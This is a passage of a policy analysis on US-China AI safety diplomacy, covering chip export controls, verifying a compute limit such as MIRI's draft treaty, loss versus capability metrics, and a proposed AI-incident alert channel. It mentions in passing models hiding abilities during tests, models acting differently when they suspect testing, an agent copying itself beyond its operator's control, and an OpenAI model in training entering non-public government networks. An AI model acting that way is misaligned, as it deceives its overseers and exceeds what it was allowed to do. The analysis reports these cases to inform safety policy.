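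The rival theory is that chip controls convince Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. The reaction to Amodei's September essay, which proposed both a slowdown and tighter controls, supports this theory. Even Chinese experts who favour cooperation took the essay as an attack. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country sees the other as the problem.

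But China has not refused to talk while the controls last, contrary to what a strong version of this theory predicts. Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September, with the controls in force. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety on the day the new rule began. The *Global Times*, which had called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook, argued in the same week that no country could solve AI's risks alone (*China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, People's Daily Online, 2026). Beijing has vowed to retaliate against chip curbs, but Shen said that the Chinese see such "noises" as a natural part of the relationship.

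Chip controls do little harm to talks about AI accidents, which require China to give up almost nothing. They are a much bigger obstacle to a limit on AI development, because they could keep China from ever reaching the agreed limit. No one has tested this directly, since Washington has never offered China such a limit, with or without the controls.

In Amodei's view, tighter chip controls would widen the American lead and so let American laboratories slow down without falling behind. But the same controls make restraint look to Beijing like a plan to keep China in second place. Controls that worked very well would also weaken Washington's motive for a deal, since it would have less reason to make concessions to China if it could slow China's progress alone.

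### A shrinking list of things to offer

Washington's options narrowed further in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang had been an influential voice in the White House on China and AI policy, and had played down AI's risks. According to Business Standard, the affair strengthened members of Congress who want stricter export controls. Any official who now proposed selling China better chips would have to explain why this would not reward smuggling.

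On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs called this use a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Access to American customers is one of the few things Chinese AI companies want and Washington controls. A promise to keep the market open to models that passed agreed safety tests could therefore have been a useful concession, but it would be difficult to make now.

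Washington can still offer cooperation that requires neither chips nor a new law. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. Under those conditions, it could warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent, hold joint exercises, or explain how it tests a model for dangerous abilities. Trump could approve all of these without contradicting anything he said in Shenzhen. A limit on AI development would require him to reverse himself, and his successor could abandon it unless Congress had written it into law.

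## Could an agreement be checked?

The United States and China could partly verify compliance with a limit on AI development using methods they already have. Satellites and suppliers' records would probably reveal a very large data centre, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn what its chips were doing. Even then, they could miss small hidden sites and new algorithms.

### How much checking each step needs

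An agreement needs more checking when a country could gain more by cheating before anyone noticed. Cheating would gain little on the lower rungs of the ladder, from the incident channel to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, so these rungs need hardly any checking beyond test calls to confirm that someone answers the channel.

Under a limit on AI development, the side that complies has to discover a secret training run before it finishes. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence agencies have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden data centre. A one-month training run would then have an 80 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while a four-month run would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). Much of verification therefore consists of making cheating slower, mainly by preventing anyone from having large numbers of unmonitored chips.

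### From the factory to the training run

Checking an agreement would start with counting chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few factories can make them, so inspectors could compare what those factories produce with what each country declares. This would miss chips sold before the count began, including smuggled ones. Huawei's chips would also be harder to count than Nvidia's, which are made mostly in Taiwan, because the Americans would need access to factories in China. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include any Nvidia chips that had arrived in breach of US export controls, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty first.

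The next task is to find the data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, news and social media posts, and documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre components. These methods work best on giant sites. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips need roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but a thousand need only about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, those thousand chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in about three months. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

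Inspectors could count the chips at a site they know about, look for hidden rooms, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends visiting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring devices. Limiting inspections in this way would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would learn nothing about undeclared buildings.

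The hardest task is establishing what the chips are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from finding them, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might one day let inspectors distinguish these uses. Reinforcement learning makes this harder. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and its developers reward success, so much of the computing consists of running the model, as it would for customers.

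### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a strict limit comes from MIRI, the group that wants to halt superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. They set these thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
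|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would be severe, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The ceiling for existing models is lower because many are already open-weight, so governments could at most try to prevent large modifications.

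Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites. It would also hand over a register of chips with their locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. By comparison, Washington's November rule on rented chips applies only above about 760 chips of similar power.

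The developer of any training run in the monitored band would have to show its code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and training could not begin until both had approved it in writing. The inspectors could not take data away. The technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

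The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, work that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², which the same 16 chips could finish in nine days.

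MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would make frontier AI more efficient. Governments could not verify such a ban by counting chips, so they would have to rely on spying, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. MIRI thinks this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It looks much less practical in China, where officials have discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk.

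Another weakness of the draft is that it appears to let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. "Challenge inspections" of suspicious sites would need approval from a council that starts with only these two countries and acts only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two would also be the closed club that Cai Cuihong opposes.

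### What should a limit measure?

MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. That choice looks worse than it did in 2025. Several American laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that to train, and many took far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts also disagree about which computation to count. Some would include only the initial training, while others would add later training and use.

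OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing industry-wide limits on a different metric, perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four. Laboratories usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These would require developers to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

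Perplexity has two advantages for an inspector. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and a laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is when Pachocki thinks some of the danger may arise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show the problem. The table uses figures from 机器之心, with abilities scored on an Anthropic index that combines many tests:

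| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A developer could change the last stage of initial training so that the model predicts text worse but performs just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. But a developer that wanted to look weak on a broad set of ability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie.

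Kaplan thinks a limit on loss might even make models less safe by pushing laboratories to apply heavier reinforcement learning to weaker base models. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests. This evidence is thin because it comes from one company's models, and the best-behaved of them was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

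Pretraining loss would be even harder to compare between countries than between companies. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's. A treaty would need a shared sample of text, and a model trained largely on Chinese might score poorly on English code even if it were capable overall. Any agreed figure could also become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. At the new rate, about 0.156 a year, loss would fall more during a year of negotiations than it did between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra.

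Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This is probably a better way to judge danger, but it needs much more access. A foreign government can estimate computing power partly from outside, but it can learn a model's loss only from the laboratory or the model itself.

Open-weight releases make this access uneven. American testers can download and examine many Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with Claude or GPT. Neither side can see the other's unreleased models, and that matters more for a race. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best released model scored 179.4. Anthropic announced that month that it would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, but Beijing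 had only the company's statement as evidence.

### China's record on inspection

China has admitted international inspectors under treaties that apply to many countries and don't cover its nuclear forces. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepts routine inspections of its chemical industry. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites, but only those it has offered. It has never joined a treaty that would let Americans count its missiles or warheads. Chinese officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side, since a small arsenal is safer when an enemy doesn't know its size or location.

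The same reasoning applies to AI, where China has far fewer chips than the United States. A register of every cluster would show Washington how well its export controls were working and which sites to strike in a war. Beijing has also resisted inspection of laboratories. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

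China and the United States held their first nuclear arms control talks in years in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, before they had got as far as inspection. A system of AI inspections would have to keep running through disputes like that one, because a few months without inspectors could be long enough for a secret training run. China still gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific that September, while the talks were suspended.

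Chinese scholars are more open to verification than this record suggests, within limits. Cai accepts exchanges of testing methods but not the "intrusive audits" that MIRI's draft would require for monitored runs. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University went further and co-wrote a paper on verification with Western and other Chinese researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and how the two countries could jointly develop tools that both trust. It cautions that some methods are much less mature than others, and that officials and companies would have to help find arrangements acceptable to both sides.

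### A technical or a political obstacle?

The obstacle to checking an agreement at large, known data centres is mainly political, because inspectors could count the chips and watch the developers work if both governments let them in. Small hidden clusters and more efficient algorithms also pose a technical obstacle, which would remain even if both governments were willing to cooperate.

China's political objection is more visible, but the United States has one too. Its companies hold the most valuable secrets, and some do intelligence work that no president would show to Chinese inspectors. The 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators test their internal models, but they have not agreed to admit evaluators sent by the Chinese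 government.

The Soviet Union also objected to inspectors on its soil. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. By the 1990s Moscow was accepting hundreds of inspections under START, the treaty that cut both sides' nuclear arsenals. AI negotiators could likewise begin with what each side can observe from outside, such as the number and size of the largest data centres. But while a satellite can identify a missile silo, it can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

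## How could US negotiators use China's signals?

American negotiators can base small, specific proposals on what Chinese leaders have said about keeping AI under human control. Chinese officials would find it awkward to reject a phrase that Xi has used, and their reactions to the details would show what Beijing means by the phrase. This won't make China keep a promise or admit inspectors, but it could make future talks more productive than the first round in Geneva in May 2024.

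### Lessons from Geneva

Before the Geneva talks, a senior American official said the focus was "how both sides define risk and safety", according to GigaLaw's *U.S., China to Discuss AI Risks Over High-Level Talks in Geneva*. But four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

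Ryan Hass, a former US official who worked on Xi's previous state visit, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, saying the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. He wants diplomats to settle the agenda before the delegations meet, and Chinese statements can help them do so. Xi had not publicly mentioned loss of control in 2024, but he has since, so American diplomats can now propose it as an agenda item in his own words and learn in advance whether the Chinese side will discuss it.

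### Quoting Xi back

US negotiators could begin a draft proposal by stating that it carries out Xi's request in Shenzhen for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Chinese negotiators could then tell their superiors that the proposal follows Xi's policy, which is safer than reporting a concession to Washington.

US negotiators should choose a quotation that fits their request. For the incident channel, the best one may be Xi's remark after the May summit that the two sides should make good use of their "political-diplomatic and military communication channels". *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the think tank IAPS, cites the remark as a possible sign of Beijing's attitude to such channels. Xi's calls for risk warning and emergency response would also suit a proposal about incidents. His line about human control would suit a proposal about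 testing.

Chinese negotiators can quote leaders' statements too. In July Xi also objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", as Thorbecke noted in a September column in Jewish World Review. If an American draft puts duties only on China, the Chinese side will probably quote that objection. It could also point out that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

US negotiators now have a better statement from Bessent to quote. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A joint statement could pair his phrase with Xi's. Both governments could easily sign it, but it would mean little until they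 specified what human control requires.

### Asking what the words mean

Because Chinese officials use "controllable" in several senses, American negotiators need to ask which one they mean. The wording of any agreed definition also matters. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China and the United States agreed in 2015 not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, so nobody could enforce the agreement. A definition of an AI incident should therefore be based on events that both sides can observe.

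Since an abstract discussion of risk failed in Geneva, American negotiators could ask about specific cases. They could ask whether Beijing would call it loss of control if an AI agent copied itself to a server outside its operator's control but did no damage, or if a model hid its abilities during a test. If Chinese officials say yes to both, they share at least part of the concern that drives alignment research. If they are interested only in chatbots that spread banned content, or in foreign software that Washington could switch off, they mean something else by "control".

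Engineers could discuss such cases without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested discussing how to evaluate the risk of losing control and how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how to build sandboxes (closed environments for experiments) that would hold these models.

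### Steps that test sincerity

A request is a good test of whether Beijing is serious about the risk of losing control of AI if a serious government would probably accept it and an unserious one would probably refuse. An agreement to meet is weak evidence because either kind of government would probably agree. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Washington starts with a 50 per cent estimate that Beijing is serious. If a serious government would attend a dialogue 95 per cent of the time and an unserious one 90 per cent of the time, attendance raises the estimate only to 51 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.85). If Washington instead requests something that a serious government would accept 80 per cent of the time and an unserious one 30 per cent, acceptance raises the estimate to 73 per cent and refusal lowers it to 22 per cent.

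Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed at the October event that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including ones already in the news. That would be a good way to start a working relationship but a poor test of sincerity, because each side would give up almost nothing. A better test would be for each side to describe an incident the other has not heard about, or an evaluation in which one of its own models misbehaved. An insincere government would probably decline or share only what it had already published.

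In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting talks with methods for testing extreme risks, such as how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's, so the Chinese side now has something to contribute. Under Singer's proposal, neither side would explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. American developers would help officials decide what is safe to say, though officials would have to keep the companies' own interests in mind.

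MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, would replace bargaining with what Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safeguard for its own benefit, whatever the other does. They point out that neither government made its 2024 promise on nuclear weapons conditional on the other's. Parallel action is less likely to collapse because neither side has a concession to withdraw. But it reveals less about Beijing's intentions, since China would do only what it already wanted. Negotiators could run a technical exchange this way and make a few specific requests separately.

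Kimmel asked 13 people which subjects the US and China could still discuss when relations were difficult. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 talks. They rated 12 topics for feasibility and value. The former officials rated only two above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Nuclear risk and several kinds of misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, ranked highest on both measures combined, but loss of control was not among the top topics. The sample is tiny and came mainly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the results suggest that loss of control, the subject of Xi's most striking phrase, may not be the easiest topic to negotiate.

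### Choosing the counterpart

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the industry ministry in the Chinese delegation to Geneva. This complicates analysts' common claim that the talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. The agencies that know about AI attended, but they did not lead the delegation. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs took this to mean that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States.

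Washington could ask for a different lead. Elmgren and Koh note that Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department and coordinates the ministry's work on AI, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Other parts of the Party-state could deliver different things:

| Counterpart | What it could deliver | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng's trade team | A quick decision from the top | Trade deadlines crowd out AI |
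| Foreign ministry | An agreed text and formal procedures | Little technical expertise |
| Cyberspace Administration | Technical contacts and orders to companies | Its main work is controlling information |
| State-backed laboratories | Methods for testing models | No authority over other companies |
| Armed forces | Warnings about military systems | China cuts these contacts first in a dispute |

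For the incident channel, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with frontier developers, represent the US, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration represent China. They would avoid the armed forces because political shocks disrupt military channels most, and the existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Civilian channels can also fail. The Chinese side did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001.

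The trade negotiators are still useful because Chinese agencies need what Chan calls a "green light from the top" before they can engage. Bessent and He could agree on which offices will run the channel and then leave the details to those offices.

### Chips and tariffs

Most American specialists who favour talks want to keep chip controls off the agenda. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington eases its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where the two sides already discuss them.

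Washington has mostly kept chip controls out of its AI talks with Beijing in 2026, and Beijing has gone along with this. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss the controls at the May summit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). Bessent also left them out of his September proposal for an alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Beijing may be flexible partly because it has become less eager for relief from the controls as its own chip industry grows, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026).

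Xi may also be willing to discuss AI safety partly to please Trump, who can restrain his own officials. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Chinese officials blame divisions inside the administration for November's new controls and so want to stay close to Trump, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). American negotiators should therefore be cautious about treating Xi's willingness to talk as evidence that he fears AI.

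The strongest argument for pressure comes from Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he also proposes confining the talks to safety, but would tighten chip controls at the same time. He estimates that this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that if China were that far behind and frightened of American AI, it would want an agreement that placed even modest limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent made a simpler version of this argument in May, when he said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead.

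China's nuclear policy counts against this theory. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's, but Kimmel observes that the country appears to be racing for parity and will not negotiate controls "from 'behind'". Some of McGuire's own evidence also counts against the theory, since he cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. A government with this view might respond to greater pressure by building chips faster.

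Keeping chip controls out of talks on warnings and testing makes sense and has worked so far. Tariffs should stay out too. If Washington cut tariffs in exchange for the incident channel, Beijing could close the channel in any later trade dispute. China has suspended unrelated contacts during a dispute before, including climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Negotiators would have to discuss chip controls in talks on a development limit, however, because the controls might keep China below the agreed ceiling.

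### A worked proposal: when must the channel be used?

The two governments have not publicly said which AI incidents require a warning. Elmgren and Koh would require warnings about sudden events that endanger life or property and call for "an urgent large-scale response". *Incident reporting*, a proposal for the two countries, covers disruptions of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour and would allow 48 hours to report them. That is too slow for the worst cases, such as an AI system interfering with nuclear command. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked, according to experts from both countries in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

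An American proposal could combine a fast alert with a slower report. Each government would alert the other within an hour, or immediately if a military network was involved, when it learned that an AI system from its territory:

- was acting without its operator's permission or no longer responded to its operator; and
- had entered a non-public network in the other country belonging to the government, the armed forces or critical infrastructure, such as power, water or banking.

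Entry alone triggers an alert under this threshold because defenders cannot tell at first whether an intruder will do damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A similar intrusion in China would require an alert under this proposal, but probably not under Elmgren and Koh's definition. An attack on an ordinary company's website would not require one, though either side could report it through the channel voluntarily. The proposal also excludes attacks by criminals using AI, because in those cases the system is obeying its operator.

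The two sides would owe each other different information, depending on where the system came from:

| | Country of origin | Country affected |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | Type of system, networks entered, whether the operator can stop it | Confirmation of receipt, whether defenders can see the intruder |
| Within 48 hours | What failed, whether the system is contained, next steps, a basic description of the model | Damage found, relevant activity logs |
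| Not required | Model weights, training data, reusable attack methods | Network designs, unrelated weaknesses |

Most of the 48-hour report comes from *Incident reporting*. The limits in the last row follow Singer's advice and should also satisfy Chinese experts such as Cai Cuihong, who oppose intrusive audits.

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Those centres are staffed around the clock and mostly send notices about the governments' own weapons. Frontier AI, however, is run by private companies, and some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed thinks a similar centre for AI would be pointless without domestic regulation, while Elmgren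 and Koh would start now because waiting for better reporting may take too long. Starting now seems reasonable for test calls. But if the deadline for a warning runs from when a government learns of an incident, governments have a reason to avoid finding out, so a binding duty to warn would need a matching duty on companies to report. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask how the United States would make companies such as OpenAI report on time.

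Beijing's answer would be informative even if it was not a plain yes:

| Beijing's answer | Likely meaning | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with a named office and a test call | It wants these warnings and can organise its agencies | Propose adding theft of AI models |
| Yes, but with no office | It values the announcement more, or its agencies disagree | Ask for a date for the first test call |
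| Alerts should be voluntary | It wants discretion, or fears that an alert will look like a confession | Accept, if regular test calls remain |
| Add content that threatens social stability | By "control" it partly means political control | Decline, and note what the request reveals |
| Ease chip controls first | It sees safety as something to trade | Send the request to the trade talks |
| No | Unclear without a reason | Offer the voluntary version |

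If Beijing asks for alerts to be voluntary, American negotiators should not take this as a sign of bad faith, since Elmgren and Koh recommend voluntary alerts, as does *Incident reporting*. Washington may prefer them too, and it should decide its own position before presenting the proposal. If Beijing agreed to the proposal, that would be good evidence that it wants to hear about escaped AI, but very weak evidence that it would accept a limit on development, which would require it to give up far more.

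A refusal could reflect distrust, a trade dispute or a quarrel between ministries. But if Beijing also turned down a voluntary version that used Xi's own words, applied equally to both countries and did not mention chips, Xi's statements about loss of control would seem to have little influence on what his diplomats may agree to.

The two sides would also need a way to check whether the channel had worked. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that would develop shared definitions and review incidents. They model it partly on regular US-China talks about military encounters at sea. When an incident became public, officials could compare what each government knew and when, which would make it harder for either government to hide a failure to warn the other.

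### Making the case in Washington

Chinese statements can also help negotiators persuade their own side. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the *Los Angeles Times* that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Disagreement over such talks does not follow party lines, according to Semafor. Negotiators can rebut the claim that Beijing will never talk about AI risks by citing Xi's request for coordination and the September agreement.

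None of this rules out McGuire's view that Beijing will talk in bad faith and use the talks to seek American technology. Sullivan is more hopeful. He believes that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi sincerely saw a need for cooperation in 2023 but felt much less urgency than the Americans, and that their urgency has since grown. Neither man can prove what Xi thinks, so a negotiator should tell Congress which requests Beijing has accepted or refused, without claiming to know whether Xi is sincere.

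Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, makes an argument for talks that holds even if McGuire is right. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Chu said in July that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what its "successes and failures" are. Chu added that the US, if shut out of China's work, could not understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but an official who repeated it in public would confirm Beijing's suspicion that the talks are a trap.

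Chinese officials can gather intelligence too. The best protection is to decide in advance what each expert may say, as Singer recommends, and to check those limits with the companies whose secrets are at risk. Washington should also expect delay. Kimmel acknowledges that either government may want talks without action, either to look responsible or to put off binding rules. Delay does little harm unless Washington postpones American safety rules and export controls to protect the talks, so negotiators should not offer to pause them. They should also set dates for practical steps, beginning with a test call.

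Some of Xi's warnings are probably meant for developing countries, whose support China wants for its own AI organisation. Even these warnings give Washington some leverage, because China would look bad in front of those countries if it refused a fair proposal that used Xi's words.

The risk negotiators can do most to reduce is that of persuading themselves that China agrees with them. Someone who has spent months collecting Chinese quotations about human control may start to see agreement in all of them, and may then assure the president that Xi shares American fears. One safeguard is to record each quotation with the original Chinese and its narrowest reasonable meaning. "Always under human control", for example, might mean only that a person must approve important decisions. The broader meaning, that people must be able to stop a system that deceives them, should go into a briefing only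 after a Chinese official has accepted it in answer to a direct question.
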